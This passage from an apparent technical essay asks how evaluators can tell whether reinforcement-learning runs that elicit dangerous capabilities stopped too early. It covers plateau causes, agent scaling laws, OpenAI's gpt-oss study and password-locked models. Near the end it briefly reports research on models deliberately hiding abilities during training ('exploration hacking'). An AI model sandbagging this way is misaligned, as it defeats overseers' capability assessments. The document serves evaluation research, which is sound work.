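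The equation gives a quick estimate of the remaining gain. Suppose a model scores 30% when its entropy is 0.30 and 42% when it is 0.10. Then a = 12 / (e^0.30 − e^0.10), or about 49 points. The remaining gain is 49 × (e^0.10 − 1), or about 5 points, so the predicted ceiling is about 47%.

This ceiling holds only if training does nothing to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues show that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely, and rises when it reinforces rare but successful ones. Their KL-Cov method penalizes the tokens that contribute most to the fall. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports that the average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 with GRPO to 52.2 with KL-Cov on Qwen2.5-32B, and from 38.6 to 40.6 on the 7-billion-parameter version. An evaluator who had extrapolated the larger model's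 GRPO run to zero entropy would therefore probably have set the model's limit too low.

A simpler remedy is to loosen the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing to the update. A token at 90% never reaches its limit, because that would be 108%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that a looser limit preserves updates that raise entropy, which partly offsets the stronger overall push towards lower entropy. On Qwen2.5-32B, loosening the limit raised the average to 47.2, a much smaller gain than KL-Cov's.

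Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy was nearly identical at each step, but the larger batch did much better on downstream benchmarks throughout. They conclude that entropy doesn't reliably predict performance. However, the larger batch also used more compute, with about 2.7 times as many episodes per step.

The two findings are compatible because the equation describes a single recipe, and a and b can differ between recipes. Entropy falls and performance rises during a run, so the two can be closely correlated even if neither causes the other. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that larger batches and groups had only a minor effect on entropy, so batch size could easily change performance without much change in the entropy curve.

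Experiments that changed entropy directly have had mixed results. The Skywork report found that faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), performance also suffered when entropy grew too high, because the model produced fewer useful attempts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites a study that improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy, and it treats the causal question as open. Low entropy is a reason to run a test with better diversity control, but entropy alone, whether low or stable, doesn't show whether the recipe is at fault.

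### A penalty that holds the model near its start

Recipes that keep GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model subtract it from the objective:

objective = GRPO objective − β × distance from the reference

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a fixed reference copy, the penalty can grow as the model improves, until it cancels most of the push towards higher reward. *Scaling Up RL* describes this problem even with a β of 0.0001. In the logs, the penalty makes up a growing part of the loss while the updates shrink.

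The researchers' solution was to replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and clear the optimiser's memory of earlier updates. They did this several times in a sequence of eight runs:

- Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. After a reset, the second run used the same settings and the scores began to rise again.
- By the end of the fifth run, gains were levelling off. The next two runs included two resets and doubled the attempts per task from 16 to 32, and validation improved further.
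- The eighth run doubled the context limit to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 attempts, with marginal gains in mathematics.

The restart after the first run is the clearest evidence that a reset can get training to improve again, because the other settings stayed the same. But it reset both the reference model and the optimiser state, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model may not have been the only obstacle. Later runs are weaker evidence because they changed even more at once.

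The whole project took about 16,000 GPU-hours and improved average success over the starting model by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains reflect new data and changed rewards as well as the resets, but they show how much improvement an evaluator could miss by treating the first stall as the end.

### When resets stop helping

NVIDIA's prolonged-training method, ProRL, eventually reached a plateau too. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps, using two different setups. One kept the original 16 attempts per task, while the other used 512 attempts per task on fewer tasks. Both raised the context limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens.

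| Continuation | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 attempts | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 attempts | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After similar amounts of time (123 and 134 hours), the version with 512 attempts was ahead by 0.8 points on mathematics, 0.7 on code and 1.4 on logic puzzles. In a separate comparison with equal training compute, across more than 10,000 problem results, it led by 0.33 points, a small but statistically clear difference. If a safety threshold were several points away, the original plateau would have been close enough.

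Liu and colleagues attribute the old plateau to insufficient exploration. In their simplified analysis of a single update, answers the model doesn't sample can reduce the total probability of correct answers, and this effect shrinks with more attempts. But the experiment didn't isolate the number of attempts, because the new recipe also used eight times as many episodes per step, which by their square-root rule should have raised the learning rate about 2.8 times. Since Khatri and colleagues saw little effect from the number of attempts at a fixed batch size, the larger batch may explain much of the gain.

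### Tasks that no longer teach

A run can level off because too few of its tasks still produce mixed groups. If only 12 of the 48 tasks in a step produce them, the update depends on 192 episodes instead of 768. The remaining tasks may be too easy or, as in the runs that start near zero, too hard. The evaluator can tell which by logging the share of groups where every episode succeeds and the share where every episode fails.

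In their early comparisons, Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling by leaving groups whose attempts all earned the same reward out of the loss calculation, and by dropping nearly solved tasks from later passes. To test whether such groups made an elicitation run level off, the evaluator can add fresh tasks that the current checkpoint solves, for instance, 20–80% of the time. Adding more attempts at the old tasks is less informative. The share of usable episodes in *BroRL* rose from 41% to 62% with 512 attempts, but a single unusual result among 512 makes the whole group count as usable.

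Reusing the same tasks is a different problem, because the model may overfit to them. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematics training with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It found that when data was limited, performance depended mainly on the total volume of training rather than the number of different samples. ScaleRL also reused its problems successfully, in a 16,000-hour run that lasted about ten times as long as the first pass through them.

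Evaluators of agents may have far fewer tasks. With a pool of 200 tasks and 48 used per step, 1,000 steps make 240 passes through the pool. The success of moderate reuse in mathematics is weak evidence that this much repetition is harmless. The direct test is to replace half of the pool with new tasks of similar difficulty and see whether held-out success starts rising again.

Making new attempts at old tasks also differs from training repeatedly on old attempts. The Skywork report found that extra updates on the same attempts sped up entropy collapse and generally reduced test performance. Reusing agent episodes this way to save money could therefore make a run level off early.

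Progress on one kind of task sometimes reduces performance on another. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks from scratch. In the game Craftax, their agents first learned to fight enemies, then fought less as they learned to enter a dungeon for a larger reward. An average over both skills would understate what the agents had learned. Separate success curves for each type of task show when this happens.

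### Settings chosen for a shorter run

Evaluators often tune a recipe in short trials and then use it for a much longer run. The best settings may change with the budget. Zheng and colleagues searched over batch sizes and learning rates at seven budgets and found that the best batch size grew as a power of compute:

best batch size ∝ C^0.39 in Starpilot, C^0.26 in Craftax

With ten times the compute, the best batch size was therefore about 2.5 times larger in the first game and 1.8 times larger in the second. The best learning rate hardly changed, though the text and the results table differ on whether it rose or fell slightly in Craftax.

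Zheng and colleagues predicted settings from runs at smaller budgets, then tested them at ten times the largest of those budgets. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best combinations tested. The exponents probably don't carry over to language models, but the pattern agrees with the batch-size results for ScaleRL. A small batch that scores best in every short trial can still make the full run level off.

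Their runs also reduced the learning rate linearly to zero over the planned length. Each budget therefore had its own complete run, since an early checkpoint from a long run wouldn't have been a fair substitute for a short one. An evaluator who suspects that a falling learning rate flattened the curve can test this by resuming at a constant rate, as described earlier.

### Instability and collapse

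The best score before a collapse isn't the recipe's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that more stable recipes could train for longer before breaking down. A looser clipping limit extended the original recipe's 3,500 GPU-hours to about 5,000, the 32-bit calculation to about 6,000, and CISPO to about 7,000. Combining the best choices allowed training for 100,000 GPU-hours.

If a run collapses, restarting it from a checkpoint saved before the collapse shows whether the collapse will recur. GSPO runs sometimes collapsed without warning. Restarting worked on the 8-billion-parameter model, but on Llama 4 Scout the instability kept returning after repeated restarts. Khatri and colleagues looked for an implementation bug and found none. When restarts keep failing, continuing with the same recipe is useless, and the evaluator has to change the loss function or another setting before drawing conclusions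 about the model.

### Testing a suspected cause

Several causes can produce the same flat curve, so it helps to log more than the reward. For example, when entropy collapses and then shoots up, *What Broke & Why* recommends checking the spread of rewards and the length of answers as well as the entropy. The table gives a first test for each cause.

| Possible cause | Signature in the logs | Change that tests it |
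|---|---|---|
| Numerical mismatch | The two programs give different probabilities for the same text with the same weights | Compute the final layer with 32-bit numbers in both |
| Length limit | A growing share of attempts ends at the limit | Test existing checkpoints with a higher limit, then resume training with it |
| Lost diversity | Entropy falls steeply and attempts in a group become alike | Resume from before the fall with a looser upper clipping limit or KL-Cov |
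| Penalty too strong | The penalty makes up more of the loss and updates shrink | Reset the reference copy, or remove the penalty |
| Tasks too easy or too hard | Few mixed groups | Add tasks of intermediate difficulty |
| Pool too small | Success rises on repeated tasks but not on held-out ones | Replace part of the pool with new tasks |
| Learning rate decayed | The curve flattens as the rate approaches zero | Resume from before the decay at a constant rate |
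| Batch too small | Downstream scores stall while in-distribution validation still rises | Resume with a larger batch and a suitably adjusted learning rate |
| Collapse | Held-out success falls suddenly, often with more truncation | Restart from a stable checkpoint; if the collapse returns, change the loss function |

Each test needs a comparison run that continues from the same checkpoint without the change. In *BroRL*, the original recipe also gained about 0.4 points on mathematics during its first 225 extra steps, so crediting the new recipe with all of the improvement would have overstated its effect. Both runs should use the same compute and held-out tasks.

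Loosening the clipping limit may not restore output diversity in a model that has already lost most of it. If the change doesn't help when training resumes from the last checkpoint, the evaluator should try it from an earlier one before ruling out the clipping limit as the cause.

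## Do the fitted curves hold for agents that act over many steps?

The best evidence for log-sigmoid curves comes from Khatri and colleagues, who trained models to answer mathematics and coding problems. They left multi-turn RL and agentic interaction to future work. Two large studies from 2026 fit scaling curves to agents, but their curves relate the final score to the training data, not to the length of an RL run. An evaluator who fits a log-sigmoid curve to an agent's run is therefore largely extrapolating from mathematics.

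### What makes agent runs harder to measure

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the resources used per episode in four kinds of training. The mathematics and coding model could call a Python interpreter. The other agents repaired code repositories, operated websites, or worked in simulated apps and households.

| Training tasks | Steps per episode | Tokens per episode | Wait per tool call | Scoring time per episode | Failed episodes | GPU utilisation |
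|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 3.4 | 2,600 | 0.9 s | 0.4 s | 7% | 61% |
| Software engineering | 18.2 | 11,400 | 6.3 s | 41 s | 19% | 38% |
| Web | 12.7 | 7,900 | 2.4 s | 1.8 s | 14% | 44% |
| Apps and households | 9.6 | 5,200 | 1.1 s | 0.9 s | 11% | 52% |

With one tool call per step, a software-engineering episode spends about 156 seconds waiting for tools and scoring, compared with 3.5 seconds for a mathematics episode. It also uses more than four times as many tokens. Allowing for failed episodes and lower utilisation, each usable episode takes roughly eight times as many GPU-hours, even if the compute per token is the same. A fixed compute budget therefore allows far fewer episodes, so the curve covers less training.

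GPU-hours also include this idle time. An agent that learns to run more tests will wait longer in each episode, so its curve can flatten when plotted against GPU-hours even if the agent learns as much per episode as before. It is probably better to fit the curve against the number of episodes and convert the result to GPU-hours afterwards.

Evaluators also test agents on fewer tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) tracked checkpoints on 50 problems. If W is 0.12, as in the earlier examples, and the agent attempts each problem once, random variation in the attempts alone gives an error of 4.9 points.

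Curve fits also become less precise when the average covers fewer tasks. *EdgeBench* found this for agents that improve during a task rather than through training. Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were less reliable on coding and planning, which they attribute to noisy RL dynamics.

### How errors compound over steps

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that every step has to succeed, and that each succeeds independently with probability p. Then:

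episode success = pⁿ

With 50 steps, the agent completes 0.5% of episodes if each step is 90% reliable, 8% at 95% and 36% at 98%. Cutting the per-step failure rate from 10% to 5% adds about 7 points, while cutting it from 5% to 2% adds almost 29. Episode success can therefore look flat while the agent is steadily getting better at single steps.

The table shows a hypothetical agent whose failure rate per step starts at 20% and falls by a fifth with each doubling of compute. The last column gives the values of a log-sigmoid curve that starts from zero and passes through the agent's success rates after four, six and eight doublings.

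| Doublings of compute | Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Fitted log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 50.1% | 26.6% |

The success rate rises by only 1.4 points in total over the first four doublings. A precise enough equivalence test with a limit of 2 points per doubling would correctly show a plateau, even though the agent's failure rate per step has more than halved.

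The fitted curve fails in a different way. Between the fourth and eighth doublings, it stays within about half a point of the true success rate, a difference that few agent evaluations could detect. But its ceiling is 27%, and the agent passes that within two more doublings. The cause is the shape of the curve. If the failure rate per step falls as a power of compute, episode success is approximately:

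S(C) = e^(−(C₁ / C)^α)

Here C₁ is the compute at which the agent succeeds 37% of the time, and α sets how fast the failure rate falls. This curve is also S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, but it is steepest at 37% instead of halfway up, and it approaches its ceiling more slowly than the early scores suggest. An evaluator who assumes a log-sigmoid can therefore underestimate the ceiling even when the measurements are accurate.

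Taking the logarithm of the success rate makes the steady progress visible:

−ln(success) = −n × ln p ≈ n × (1 − p)

In the example, this quantity falls by about a fifth with every doubling from the start. But measuring it takes many attempts, because the evaluator has to see some successes even when they are very rare.

The example assumes that training keeps making the agent better at single steps, which may be optimistic for RL with a pass-or-fail reward. At a 0.5% success rate, only about 8% of groups of 16 attempts contain both passes and failures. The agent might improve more slowly than the example suggests, or stall before it reaches the steep part of the curve.

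### When steps are not independent

Real agents can often repair their mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always make the episode fail. Suppose a task needs 50 successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure only uses up one turn. With a limit of 50 turns, the agent completes the task 0.5% of the time. With 55 turns it completes the task 52% of the time, and with 60 turns, 97%. The agent is identical in all three cases, so a low plateau may reflect the turn limit more than the agent's ability.

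Mistakes also cluster on particular tasks. If an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of the tasks and 90% on the other half, its average reliability is about 95%. The formula gives a success rate of 7% over 50 steps, but the true rate is 48%, because the agent completes nearly all of the easier tasks.

The final agent that Golubev and colleagues trained shows this kind of clustering. It solved 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt and 58.4% at least once in ten attempts. If every problem had the same 39% chance of success, the agent would have solved over 99% of them within ten attempts. Differences in task length could explain some of the gap, but random slips at a constant rate on tasks of similar length could not.

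Dependence between steps can also cause tests of isolated steps to overestimate how often an agent succeeds over a whole episode. An agent that misreads the task at the start, for example, may carry out every later step competently and still fail.

An evaluator can check the independence model by comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the model holds and all steps are equally reliable, a 36% success rate on 50-step tasks implies about 13% on 100-step tasks. If the measured rate is very different, the formula shouldn't be used to forecast longer tasks.

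### Scaling curves for agentic training data

He and colleagues asked how the final score depends on the data used for RL. They varied three quantities, one at a time:

- the number of distinct tasks;
- the number of distinct environments, each with its own combination of tools, data format, behaviour and scoring interface;
- the number of episodes for each pairing of a task with an environment.

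A new mathematics problem for the same Python tool counts as a new task, while a version of the tool that doesn't keep variables between calls counts as a new environment.

For each final score, they calculated L = −ln(max(success rate, 0.01)). The floor of 1% prevents L from becoming infinite when the agent never succeeds, but it also hides any progress below 1%, including the first three doublings in the invented example. They then fitted a power law to L, with D as the amount of data:

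L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L∞ is the part that more data can't remove. A larger exponent α means that L falls faster as the data grows. Their exponents for Qwen3-8B, with the half-widths of 95% intervals, were:

| What increases | Mathematics and coding | Software engineering | Apps and households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.03 |
| Tasks | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
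| Episodes per pairing | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |

In mathematics and coding, doubling the number of environments would remove 25% of the reducible part of L, compared with 16% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the episodes. He et al. found the same ordering in other models and with a second RL algorithm, but they claim only the ordering, not the exact values.

They also tested a forecast outside the fitted range. They used results from 4- and 8-billion-parameter models at four small compute budgets to predict the score of a 14-billion-parameter model at four times the largest of those budgets. The prediction was 51.7%, with a margin of 1.6 points, and three actual runs averaged 51.3%. But the test used mathematics and coding tasks that averaged only 3.4 steps, so it is weak evidence about longer episodes.

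Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. In a preliminary experiment on mathematics and coding, increasing the number of environments from 128 to 512 raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 30.4% to 31.5%. With the reported exponent of 0.41 and an L∞ of 0.10, the same increase should have raised it to about 49%. The preliminary results also don't clearly support the ordering. Quadrupling the episodes per pairing from 2 to 8 added 5.2 points, while quadrupling the environments from 64 to 256 added 3.1. The tests cover different parts of each range, so they don't refute the ordering, but the exponents aren't a sound basis for planning a run until someone explains the discrepancy.

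The compute figures have a similar problem. He and colleagues report that a standard run of the 4-billion-parameter model takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 5 GPU-hours. Their token counts imply that a run of that length updates the weights on about 3.2 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, those updates alone would take about 30 times the stated compute.

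He and colleagues made a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on the fitted exponents. With compute and the total number of environments fixed, they trained software-engineering agents on either 64 variants of one repository or eight variants of each of eight repositories. The success rate on unfamiliar repositories was 18.0% after training on one repository and 26.1% after training on eight. A plateau reached on a narrow set of environments could therefore be well below what the same compute could achieve with a broader set.

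None of this establishes the shape of an agent's learning curve during training. Every standard run lasted 1,000 updates, which He and colleagues say was enough to reach a plateau in every domain. They don't state how much further improvement they could rule out, and some of their settings may have made the runs level off early. They penalised drift from a fixed reference model with a coefficient (β) of 0.001, ten times the strength that NVIDIA's researchers found could stall a run. They also limited episodes outside mathematics and coding to 16,384 tokens, which probably cut off a fair number of software-engineering episodes, since those averaged 11,400 tokens.

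### A tool-use scaling law without reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models of four sizes, none of them with RL. They judged that running RL for every setting would be too expensive, so they trained the models to imitate successful episodes from a stronger model, GLM-5.2.

They generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps and varied four things: the number of apps (A), the number of tasks per app (T), the number of starting databases for each task (S), and the amount of irrelevant data in each database (D). They fitted the score with:

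score = σ(c₀ + c_A × log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T × log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other constants are fitted separately for each model size. The left factor is the ceiling on the score, which rises with the variety of apps and databases. The right factor gives how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows. The untrained model has a score of 0, and the best result of any model in the study has a score of 1.

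For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted ceiling is 0.67 with eight apps, one database per task and a moderate amount of irrelevant data (D = 2). It rises to 0.89 with 64 apps, four databases per task and more irrelevant data (D = 4). According to the fit, adding more tasks in the same eight apps would never close this gap.

Training data that gives the best results in a short experiment can have a lower performance ceiling. With 64 to 512 training tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model did best when the tasks came from eight apps, but with 4,096 or more, it did clearly better when they came from 64 apps. Szot and colleagues found a similar reversal with a dataset from another source. An evaluator who uses a short trial to choose training tasks could therefore pick a set that levels off early in the full run.

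To test extrapolation, the researchers left out the quarter of the runs with the most training compute and fitted the formula to the rest. The runs left out used up to 16 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks. The error varied by model size, averaging 0.004 for the smallest model and 0.051 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

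This is a longer extrapolation than any of the successful forecasts from RL runs, but the extra compute went into more demonstrations, each of which the model saw at most once. In an elicitation run, the model usually makes new attempts at a fixed set of tasks, and what it learns depends on which attempts succeed. The result is good evidence that the composition of the data affects the ceiling for imitation, but it can't show that an RL run is predictable over a 16-fold increase in compute.

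### Were published agent runs still rising when they stopped?

Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on software-repair tasks. They first fine-tuned it on its own successful episodes, then ran RL in two stages. The second stage doubled the turn limit and the context limit (from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens), and used a larger batch and a harder selection of tasks. The table gives average success rates over ten test runs, with standard errors.

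| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | New problems, May | New problems, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20.5 ± 0.4 | 22.5 ± 1.2 | 21.0 ± 1.5 |
| After stage 1 | 35.7 ± 0.3 | 36.5 ± 1.6 | 31.2 ± 0.8 |
| After stage 2 | 39.0 ± 0.5 | 35.0 ± 1.5 | 31.7 ± 1.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the second stage of training added 3.3 points, far more than the noise between test runs. But the researchers tested each checkpoint at the context length used to train it, so the final agent also had twice as much context. Testing the stage 1 checkpoint at the longer context length would have separated the effect of the extra context from the effect of the extra training.

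The second stage produced no detectable gain on the two sets of newer problems, but the sets are too small to establish a plateau. The published percentages imply only about 40 problems in each. For the June set, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is a gain of about 3 points, nearly as large as the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

These scores don't show whether either stage was still improving when it ended. The 15-point gain in stage 1 is only the difference between two checkpoints. The training reward would be a poor substitute, because its length penalty was so strong that a success using every allowed turn earned 0, the same as a short failure.

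*SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an automated system for building training environments from public code and reports a second software-engineering run. The researchers removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the starting model, then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens of context per episode. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

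The run clearly improved the agent, but *SWE-Universe* doesn't give the score at the end of the run or the reason for stopping, so we can't use the 42.0% to estimate the recipe's ceiling. The paper also gives a longer series of scores that climb steadily over 2,000 steps, but these come from supervised training of a different model on successful episodes.

For web agents, the most direct evidence is He and colleagues' statement that their runs had levelled off by 1,000 updates, but they don't give a measured slope. Evaluators can't yet apply a typical run length or curve steepness from these agent runs to a new one, so the evidence that a run has converged has to come mainly from that run and its repeats.

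## How can an evaluator tell whether a run stopped too early?

The curves from a single run don't fully show whether it stopped too early, so an evaluator who needs a firmer answer has to do more training and see what changes. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss reports little evidence from such additional training.

### What published elicitation runs report

Wallace and colleagues started both runs from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b and used the same RL software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They don't state how many steps or GPU-hours the runs took, so a reader can't tell whether the runs used nearly all of the seven-figure budget they assume an adversary has, or only a small fraction of it.

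For the biology run, Wallace and colleagues plot the score on a set of free-response questions against training steps, on a linear axis. The released model refuses to answer most of these questions, so its score starts near zero, and part of the rise comes from the model no longer refusing. They also trained a version of gpt-oss that answers dangerous questions but has no extra biology training. A curve that started from that version would show more clearly whether the model's ability was still growing at the end. Wallace and colleagues give no stopping rule for this run.

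The cybersecurity run trained on 264 challenges and used early stopping on Cybench, but the paper includes no training curve for it. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the measurement error. The model scored 0% at breaking into simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already had extensive training as a general agent, and that most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. That explanation is plausible, but too short a run or too few tasks could have produced the same scores.

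They also tried other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of OpenAI's o3 model and having gpt-oss propose several commands at each step and pick the best. None added more than four points. This is some evidence that the choice of method wasn't the main obstacle, but it doesn't show what a longer RL run would have done.

Wallace and colleagues, who presented the study at ICLR 2026, conclude that the fine-tuned models remain below o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) goes further, reporting that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either domain, even with robust fine-tuning. The scores support this finding for the checkpoints OpenAI tested. The study doesn't report a test for a plateau, so extending the finding to everything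 an adversary could do with a seven-figure budget relies mostly on the quality of OpenAI's training methods.

A study that claims only a lower bound doesn't need such a test. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines how much an agent can improve with very little compute, so it gives its adversary just 8 GPU-hours. One method it considers is fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. A better result from a longer run would only strengthen the paper's argument that risk assessments have to allow for this kind of improvement.

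*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a later study of open-weight models, focused on the length of training. It tested safeguards designed to survive further fine-tuning, using supervised training at three learning rates with the length fixed at three passes through the data, and plotted results at 21 checkpoints. In all 72 runs, the safeguards were weaker at the end than at release. The intermediate checkpoints, unlike this comparison, can show how much the second half of training contributed. The study measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, so its results don't indicate how long a model takes to learn a difficult skill.

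### Longer runs, new seeds and changed recipes

The most direct test is to continue the same recipe to twice the compute. The evaluator resumes from the last checkpoint with the optimiser's saved state, keeps the learning rate constant, and measures how much the score changes over the added compute. A clear rise shows that the run stopped too early. If the score doesn't rise, an equivalence test can show how large a gain the extension rules out.

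Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems use a similar check. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and colleagues to plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and confirm that doubling the iterations doesn't help. Carlini and colleagues also observe that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. One doubling is a modest test by that standard, since a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

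Repeating the run from the start with another seed shows whether the first run stalled by bad luck. Resuming from the last checkpoint with a new seed takes less compute, but anything that went wrong earlier carries over.

A few stalled runs can't rule out that other runs would do much better. If a share q of runs would break through to a higher score, the chance that n runs all stall is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on q of 63% after three stalled runs, so more than half of runs could still break through. After ten stalled runs, the limit is 26%.

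To test whether the training recipe is limiting the model, the evaluator can continue from the last checkpoint with one change to the recipe, chosen to address a cause of the early plateau that seems likely from the logs. The evaluator then compares this branch with the run extended under the old recipe. If the branch clearly does better, the old plateau was not the model's limit.

The more branches the evaluator tries, the more likely one is to come out ahead by chance. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the winner again with fresh attempts, as with the best of several checkpoints.

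A branch that doesn't help is much weaker evidence than one that does. It may have been too short, or the change may work only in combination with another, such as a higher turn limit together with tasks that need the extra turns. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which changing the seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data overturned the original conclusions about two safeguards. An evaluator who has tried three branches has covered only a small part of what an adversary might try.

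### Running the pipeline where the answer is known

If the scoring program has a bug or the updates barely change the weights, the original run, the extension, the repeats and most branches will be flat. To rule this out, the evaluator can run the same pipeline on a model or task where improvement is known to be possible. For software agents, for example, the evaluator could try to reproduce the rise from 20.5% to 35.7% on SWE-bench Verified that Golubev and colleagues reported.

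Reproducing a published gain shows that the pipeline works, but not how close it gets to the model's limit. For that, the evaluator needs a model whose ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by hiding an ability behind a password:

1. Produce good answers to a set of tasks with a strong model.
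2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate those answers, which it does badly.
3. Train a copy of the strong base model to give good answers if the prompt contains the password, and to imitate the weaker model otherwise.
4. Try to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password, and compare the result with the score that the locked model gets with it.

In a talk about the work, Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, explains the advantage of this design. The researchers know that the ability is there, so they know what score to aim for and whether the elicitation succeeded. A natural measure is the share of the hidden performance that training recovers:

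share recovered = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 42% after training, the share is 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried two iterative RL methods, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers selected the 64 best answers for it to train on. They also ran 12 rounds of iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model gave two answers to each of 1,100 problems and learned to prefer the better one.

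Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming problems and explaining errors in code if the locked model's initial answers were good enough. They did worse on the MATH dataset when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics. According to Krasheninnikov, RL worked well on the same dataset when the locked behaviour was stronger. When the locked model produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, RL couldn't find good answers to reinforce.

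The selection rules help explain this. If fewer than 64 of the 640 answers are correct, expert iteration fills the remaining places with randomly chosen wrong ones. At a 2% success rate, the model would train on about 13 correct answers and 51 wrong ones. Iterated DPO learns only from problems where the two answers get different scores. If every problem had a 2% success rate, it would learn from about 43 of the 1,100 problems in each round, and at 0.1% from only about two.

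Greenblatt and colleagues say they ran expert iteration until convergence, but they report a fixed number of rounds and no criterion for a plateau. The missing criterion hardly matters where the score came close to the known target, but on MATH a reader can't tell whether more rounds would have helped.

When a password-locked model was trained to explain errors in code by supervised fine-tuning on reference explanations, a few examples produced most of the improvement. Its score then stayed well below what it reached with the password, however many examples were added. Training on the strong model's own answers brought the score close to that level, so the plateau came from the choice of demonstrations. Without the password, an evaluator could easily have mistaken the plateau for the model's limit.

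A short stage of supervised training before RL, on answers from a model of intermediate strength, also often let RL reach a high score in fewer steps. The researchers found that this stage should end earlier than the validation score would suggest, so the checkpoint that scores best before RL may not be the best one to start from.

These tests were probably easier than a real elicitation run. The weak model had learned to imitate good answers, so the locked model's output still gave RL something to reinforce. The researchers also hid most of the abilities by fine-tuning, which may be easy to reverse. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The RL runs took only about 3 GPU-hours each, and none involved an agent working over many turns.

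Passing a test like this shows that a pipeline can recover an ability the model already has, but not that it can teach a new one over thousands of steps. The test is most informative when its starting success rate, episode length and number of training steps match those of the real run. The evaluator could lock an agent by training it to imitate a weaker agent's episodes. It would be a mistake to use the share recovered as a correction factor, for example by dividing the real run's gain by 0.8, because the real run may fall short by a different proportion.

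A model might also deliberately avoid showing an ability during training so that RL can't reinforce it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studied this in a simulation of OpenAI's biology setup.

### A run that ends at 40%

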